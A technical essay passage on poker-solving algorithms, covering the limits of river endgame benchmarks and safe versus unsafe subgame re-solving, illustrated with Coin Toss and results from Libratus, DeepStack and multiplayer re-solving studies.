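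Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, found that updating the players in turn consistently beat updating them simultaneously across 47 matrix games, Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a form of liar's dice. Prediction beat plain alternating updates on some games and lost on others, depending on the payoffs and the depth of the tree. A river endgame result about update order is therefore more likely to hold on other games than one about prediction.

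None of the studies by Zhang, by Ren, or by Li and Huang includes a hold'em endgame. Their poker games are Kuhn and Leduc, and in 2020 the ranking on Kuhn poker was the opposite of the ranking on the river. So the recent evidence that rankings vary between games is strong, but the evidence about hold'em still comes from a small number of subgames.

### What a single final round leaves out

A river endgame also omits much of what a solver has to do earlier in the same hand. No cards arrive after the opening deal, so the solver handles no chance events between decisions. On the turn there are 48 possible river cards, and each produces a different ranking of the hands. In the games Li and Huang used for timing on graphics processors, the river game has 3,000 information sets for 100 hands per player, or 15 for each hand. The turn game has 83,040 for only 12 hands per player, or 3,460 for each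 hand, partly because it has a second round of betting.

A river comparison doesn't test how well a program spreads its work over many possible next cards, or whether it should sample them. Gurobi's two linear-programming methods swapped places in the ranking on the 2020 turn endgame, which suggests that the extra round can matter. The evidence is more reassuring for the choice between versions of CFR, since discounted CFR did at least as well as CFR+ on both turn endgames in 2019.

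River endgames don't test potential-aware methods of grouping hands, because with no cards to come, a hand's potential is just its present strength. On the turn boards in Li and Huang's language-model experiments, which allow flush and straight draws, using 50 groups, potential-aware grouping cut exploitability by more than half compared with grouping by average chance of winning.

Rankings of grouping methods can also fail when the rules change but the round doesn't. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) compares grouping by rank with grouping by chance of winning. On a hold'em endgame, grouping by rank gave strategies 3 to 9 percent more exploitable than grouping by chance of winning. On double-board hold'em, it gave strategies 7 to 10 times as exploitable, presumably because a hand can be strong on one board and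 weak on the other. A two-dimensional version of rank fixed this, and with 200 groups its strategies were less than a third as exploitable as those from grouping by chance of winning.

The tree of a river endgame is also shallow. Programs for longer games save time by pruning unpromising branches or stopping the search early. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* used neither technique, nor hand grouping, in its river comparison with PokerRL. The paper cites earlier work in which pruning and grouping made CFR up to a hundred times faster. That speedup is far larger than the sevenfold difference in exploitability between the two programs, so the techniques left out of the test could matter more than the components it compared.

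A solver can visit every state of a river in each iteration. In a large game it has to sample, and then the noise in its estimates becomes a problem. Suppose an action really earns $100 and the solver samples it one time in 20. To be right on average, it has to record $2,000 when it samples the action and $0 otherwise. A learned baseline reduces the swings. If the baseline is $90, the solver records

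$$90+\frac{100-90}{0.05}=290$$

dollars when it samples the action and $90 otherwise, which also averages $100. A river endgame can show whether such a technique works, but a solver that simply visits every state doesn't need it there.

Flop hold'em gives some evidence from a larger game. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* tested several programs on it against rule-based opponents. A sampled version of Deep CFR without a baseline lost 7.8 chips a hand, and DREAM, a related program with a learned baseline, lost 2.0. Two solvers that combined a baseline with discounting won 11.6 and 11.3. These programs differ in other ways too, so the baseline accounts for only part of the improvement. The solver that won 11.3 also used prediction, which made no visible difference in this game.

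Finally, every line of river betting ends in a fold or a showdown with a known payoff. A program that solves an earlier round often has to stop before the end of the hand and estimate what each player's cards are worth from there. River tests don't need these estimates, but their quality and speed can change which solver is faster. For example, the 2025 meta-learning solver was slower than CFR+ on rivers but could overtake it if every step required a slow estimate.

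### Poker endgames as a test for poker programs

Someone building a poker program could argue that Battleship is irrelevant. DeepStack and Libratus solved parts of a hand within seconds during play, and Li and Huang chose fixed boards and ranges for their timing games because they reproduce this repeated solving. For such a program, a solver that performs best on hold'em endgames is a better choice than one that performs best on pursuit games. Discounting has done well on hold'em endgames from 2019 to 2026, which supports this argument.

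The reply is convincing for the choice of a CFR variant on the river. It is weaker for a whole program, because Libratus began re-solving on the turn, and a program that starts earlier also depends on card grouping, sampling or value estimates. There is also little evidence from the turn. The solver comparisons of 2019 and 2020 used only three turn endgames in total, one of them with very short betting. A developer choosing a solver for the turn would learn more from a dozen turn endgames with full ranges and different pot sizes than from another river endgame.

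If hold'em endgames are the right test because poker programs have to solve them, then a win on them is a reason to use a solver for poker, but not necessarily for other games. The river ranking, which puts predictive CFR+ behind discounted CFR, would have misled a developer working on Fog of War chess.

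## Why solving endgames does not solve the whole game

A poker program that plays the earlier rounds from a good blueprint strategy and solves whichever river comes up to within 1 mbb may not be close to equilibrium overall. This can happen even if the blueprint and every endgame solution are exact. The same approach does work in chess.

### Two small counterexamples

Ganzfried and Sandholm use a version of rock-paper-scissors to prove that solving an endgame exactly does not solve the whole game. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. If a solver treats player 2's decision as an endgame and uses player 1's exact equilibrium range, always choosing rock is an exact solution with a Nash gap of zero, because it breaks even against that range. In the whole game, however, player 1 can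 beat that strategy every time by choosing paper.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss, in which the range can also be wrong. Only player 1 sees whether a coin lands heads or tails. Player 1 can then sell the coin, which earns $0.50 for heads and loses $0.50 for tails, or play. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

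If player 2 guesses heads with probability $h$, playing earns player 1 an average of $1-2h$ with heads and $2h-1$ with tails. The most player 1 can average over the whole game is therefore

$$\tfrac12\max(0.5,\;1-2h)+\tfrac12\max(-0.5,\;2h-1).$$

This is lowest at $h=1/4$, where it equals zero. Swapping the two sale prices changes the best $h$ to 3/4 but leaves the guessing endgame the same. A solver given only the endgame therefore can't determine which answer is right.

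Suppose the blueprint has player 1 play three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. By Bayes' rule, the coin is heads 60 percent of the time when player 2 guesses. Against that range, the exact solution is to always guess heads, which wins player 2 an average of $0.20. But player 1 can respond by always selling heads and always playing tails, which wins player 1 an average of $0.75.

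Player 2's blueprint was already poor. It guesses heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a dollar. But player 1 could average at most $0.50 against it, so solving the endgame exactly made player 2 more exploitable. A poker opponent can exploit a river solution in the same way by betting the turn with hands that the blueprint would have checked. This changes the opponent's range on the river but not the cards, pot or stacks.

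### Unsafe re-solving against programs and people

Hold'em rivers are less extreme than these examples because the opponent can still bet, raise and fold, whereas player 1 in rock-paper-scissors has no decisions left in the endgame and can't punish a bad strategy there. More generally, Ganzfried and Sandholm show that if every strategy exploitable by more than $\varepsilon$ in the whole game is also exploitable by more than $\delta$ within the endgame, then an endgame solution accurate to $\delta$, combined with the earlier strategy, is within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, $\varepsilon$ is 1 however small $\delta$ is. Ganzfried and Sandholm leave open whether any form of poker has a usefully small $\varepsilon$.

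Their case for unsafe re-solving therefore rests on experiments. They started with a version of the program that won the 2014 computer poker competition and added a river solver that took both ranges from the blueprint. In the earlier example hand, where the program held a ten and an eight and could not win at showdown, the whole procedure took about seven seconds. In the solution, the program checks 74 percent of the time and otherwise bluffs, usually betting two-thirds of the pot or the full pot.

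The program played with and without the solver against Hyperborean and Slumbot, the two strongest entries from 2013. To reduce the effect of luck, only hands in which both versions reached a river were counted. The solver gained 87 ± 50 mbb per hand against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Roughly three hands in ten counted, so the gain averaged over all hands was about a third as large. Counting only hands in which both versions reached the same river would have biased the result, because a line of betting that occurs 1 percent of the time would have counted only when both versions followed it, or about once in 10,000 hands.

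The two versions differed in more than the accuracy of their river play. The version without the solver always took its most likely river action, because its designers didn't trust the exact frequencies in the blueprint, while the version with the solver randomized among its actions. The opponents were also computer programs, which mostly play a fixed strategy rather than adjusting to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

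Claudico used an unsafe endgame solver on the river in 2015 and lost to four professionals by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 92 mbb per hand. According to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Doug Polk, one of the four, considered the river the strongest part of Claudico's play. That is only one expert's opinion, but it suggests that an unsafe solver can improve play in practice, even though it isn't guaranteed to.

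### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, introduced the first method for solving an endgame separately while keeping a guarantee for the whole game. The program no longer assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint. It solves an enlarged endgame in four steps:

1. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program calculates the most that hand could earn in the endgame against the program's own blueprint.
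2. An opening deal gives the program a hand from its own range. It gives the opponent a hand as if the opponent had done everything possible to reach this endgame.
3. The opponent looks at their hand and either takes the amount from step 1, which ends the game, or enters the endgame.
4. The program solves this enlarged game and uses only its own half of the solution.

If the program kept playing its blueprint, every opposing hand would win at most its amount from step 1. A solution must do at least as well, so no opposing hand gains from the change. The program is therefore no more exploitable than before, whatever range the opponent arrives with.

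In Coin Toss, the amounts are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. Always guessing heads no longer works, because player 1 would enter with tails and earn $1. Any $h$ from 1/2 to 3/4 is a solution. The blueprint is also a solution, even with its pointless forfeits, because the method only prevents the strategy from getting worse.

Maxmargin solving has a stricter goal, which is to make the smallest margin as large as possible. An opposing hand's margin is its amount from step 1 minus what it could earn by entering. In Coin Toss, the margins are $2h-1$ for heads and $1.5-2h$ for tails. The smaller margin is largest at $h=5/8$, where both are $0.25.

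Brown and Sandholm's reach solving adds credit for the opponent's earlier mistakes. Against the blueprint, playing with heads earns $0, but selling would have earned $0.50. Player 1 gives up $0.50 by entering the endgame with heads, so player 2 can let heads earn up to $0.50 more there without making it worth playing. This raises the amount for heads to $0.50. The amount for tails stays the same because playing tails was not a mistake. The margins are now equal at $h=1/2$. In hold'em, the method lets a program guard less against a seven and a two, which an opponent should have folded before the flop.

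The program must not count the same credit twice. If one mistake can lead to two equally likely endgames, an extra $0.50 in each averages $0.50, and so does an extra $1 in only one of them. An extra $1 in both would make the mistake profitable. Poker has so many possible next cards that safe shares of the credit are very small, so Brown and Sandholm also tested larger shares, which weaken the guarantee.

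The last variation replaces the amounts from step 1 with estimates of what each hand would earn if the program played the endgame as well as possible. In Coin Toss, the correct estimates are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, which make the equilibrium, $h=1/4$, the only solution.

| Player 2's strategy in Coin Toss | Chance of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with forfeits | $0.50 |
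| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Re-solving with an opt-out | 1/2 to 3/4 if it never forfeits | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with credit for mistakes | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Opt-out with correct estimates | 1/4 | $0 |

Using estimates removes the guarantee that the program will never do worse than its blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm prove a weaker one. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, maxmargin solving produces a strategy at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the endgames. They argue that even a poor blueprint can give good estimates. In one small version of hold'em, a very coarse blueprint had strategies exploitable for 75 and 58 mbb per hand, but its estimate of the value of the game was off by only 2 mbb.

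### Exploitability in larger games

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on versions of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop or turn betting. The games allow only a few bet sizes, so they could calculate exploitability over the whole hand. Each blueprint sorts the hands in the last round into a limited number of groups, while the re-solved strategy treats every hand separately. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand for four of the nine combinations of game and blueprint.

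| | Small flop game, 30,000 groups | Large flop game, 2,000 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 165 | 41 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 38 | 397 | 79 |
| Opt-out | 5.4 | 102 | 23 | 252 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 78 | 20 | 234 |
| Maxmargin with credit for mistakes | 4.1 | 72 | 19 | 234 |
| Opt-out with estimates | 2.4 | 42 | 30 | 76 |
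| Estimates, credit and allowance for error | 2.3 | 39 | 9.8 | 73 |

Unsafe re-solving was less exploitable than opt-out and both forms of maxmargin in eight of the nine combinations, often by a wide margin. In the ninth, the large flop game with the most detailed blueprint, it was almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint it was meant to improve, so a good blueprint does not prevent such failures. The method in the last row treats its estimates as uncertain and will let one opposing hand earn slightly more than its estimate if another then earns much less. It was less exploitable than unsafe re-solving in six of the nine combinations and never much more exploitable in the other three.

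Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus gives results for the small flop game that are ten times as large as these, so one of the two papers presumably has a misplaced decimal point. The ranking of the methods is the same either way.

### How Libratus used re-solving

When a hand first reached the turn, Libratus re-solved once with the unsafe method, which omits the opt-out, because that method often works well and needs less precomputed information. After that, it re-solved safely each time the opponent bet, which also let it respond to bet sizes it had not included in advance. Its blueprint sorted 55 million possible turn hands into 2.5 million groups and 2.4 billion river hands into 1.25 million, but the re-solved strategies treated each hand separately.

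Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of re-solving by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. The blueprint alone lost 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, and the version with full re-solving won 63 ± 28. Because Baby Tartanian8 rounds unfamiliar bets to sizes on its own menu, they also tested a version of Libratus that used only bets from that menu. It still won 59 ± 28, so most of the improvement came from re-solving rather than from confusing the opponent with unusual bets. Libratus then beat the four professionals by 147 mbb per hand.

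DeepStack, the other successful no-limit program of that period, doesn't use the opponent's range as an input when it re-solves. It stores its own range and, for each hand the opponent could hold, an amount that hand may earn (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). It updates both after its own action. When a new public card is dealt, it updates the amounts and removes impossible hands from its range. It changes neither after the opponent acts, so it never has to infer anything about the opponent's cards from their bet.

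A Libratus endgame fixes both players' ranges, as unsafe re-solving does. A benchmark for safe re-solving would need a range for the program and a value for each of the opponent's hands. The computation is similar, so solvers probably run at similar speeds on both problems, but a low Nash gap on the unsafe problem does not guarantee a low gap over the whole hand.

### Choosing among the safe solutions

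Re-solving with an opt-out can have infinitely many solutions, and some do worse than others in the whole game. In Coin Toss, $h=1/2$ and $h=3/4$ both solve the enlarged endgame, but player 1 can win $0.25 on average against the first and $0.50 against the second. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) traces the problem to hands with which the opponent always opts out. A solution can play badly against those hands and still solve the enlarged endgame, but the real game has no opt-out, and the hands may come up often.

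Their solution is to make the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, in proportion to the blueprint's range, and then shrink that probability towards zero. Among the safe solutions, this favours those that do well against the blueprint's range. They tested it on Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and liar's dice, using blueprints of varying quality. It rarely did harm and sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. In Leduc, the improved opt-out method also beat maxmargin, which researchers had generally considered the better of the two. Kubíček and colleagues explain that maxmargin concentrates on the hands where the blueprint leaves least room for improvement, which may not be the hands that matter.

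In Coin Toss, maxmargin's only solution is $h=5/8$, which is worse than the best opt-out solution, $h=1/2$. The new method would instead choose $h=3/4$, the worst of the safe solutions that never forfeit, because the blueprint has player 1 playing more often with heads and the best response plays only tails. This strategy is still no more exploitable than the blueprint, but it again depends on an assumed range.

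In the same experiments, unsafe re-solving performed well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. This is consistent with its failure in the large flop game when it used the most detailed blueprint. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet applied their method to hold'em, so it is unknown how large any improvement there would be.

### More than two players

The safety argument also depends on having only two players, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a three-player example where the argument fails. At first all three players earn zero and none can gain by changing strategy. The program then switches to an action that takes 1 from the second player and gives 1 to the third. Its own payoff is still zero, but the second player can now gain 1 by responding differently. The second player's best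 possible payoff hasn't risen, so checking that player alone would not reveal the problem.

They measure the largest amount that any single player could gain by changing strategy, and prove that re-solving raises it by at most the sum of four terms:

$$A+\varepsilon+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

Here $A$ is the most the program could have gained by improving its endgame play against the blueprint, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of that gain the new strategy misses. Each $M_q$ measures how far opponent $q$ can exceed the amounts the blueprint allowed. The last term, $\Theta$, is an upper bound on how much the players' combined winnings can change, and is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut of the pot.

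The program calculates a version of this bound after each re-solve and keeps its blueprint if the result is too high. Ordinary re-solving with an opt-out raised the largest possible gain by more than 2 percent of an ante in 29 percent of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 2 percent of cases in three-player Leduc. The check rejected every harmful change, but it accepted only 41 percent of all changes in Kuhn, compared with 86 percent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn, re-solving took almost three hours and the check took less than half a minute.

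River endgames are tiny, and the proven guarantee for re-solving requires solving to the end of the hand. Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em, re-solves without that guarantee. A benchmark built from two-player rivers can't detect transfers of winnings between opponents, because each player has only one opponent.

### What fixed ranges leave out

A solver's score on a river endgame doesn't depend on the quality of the blueprint that produced the ranges. Moravčík and colleagues report that four competition programs, including leading entries from 2016, could each be beaten for more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what a player loses by always folding. Neither solving the river perfectly nor safe re-solving would fix such a program's play in the first three rounds, so an opponent could still profit from its mistakes before the river begins.

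The ranges can also misrepresent the program's own play. Before the river, Claudico removed its less likely actions and so arrived with a narrower set of hands than its blueprint implied, but its solver used the ranges from the unmodified blueprint. The designers chose this deliberately, because with a range of only a few hands the solver would have computed a strategy as if the opponent almost knew Claudico's cards, and would have played very cautiously. The solver could have reached a Nash gap of zero on a benchmark with either range, so the designers would have needed to test complete hands to find out which was better.

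A Nash gap doesn't measure how much a strategy would win from opponents who make mistakes. Removing unlikely actions from the last two rounds of Libratus's blueprint changed its result against Baby Tartanian8 from a loss of 8 mbb per hand to a win of 18, although the confidence intervals overlap. Brown and Sandholm note that the same change makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. Results against other programs can also vary by game. When Kubíček and colleagues matched re-solving methods against each other, unsafe re-solving did well and maxmargin did badly in Goofspiel, but the reverse happened in liar's dice.
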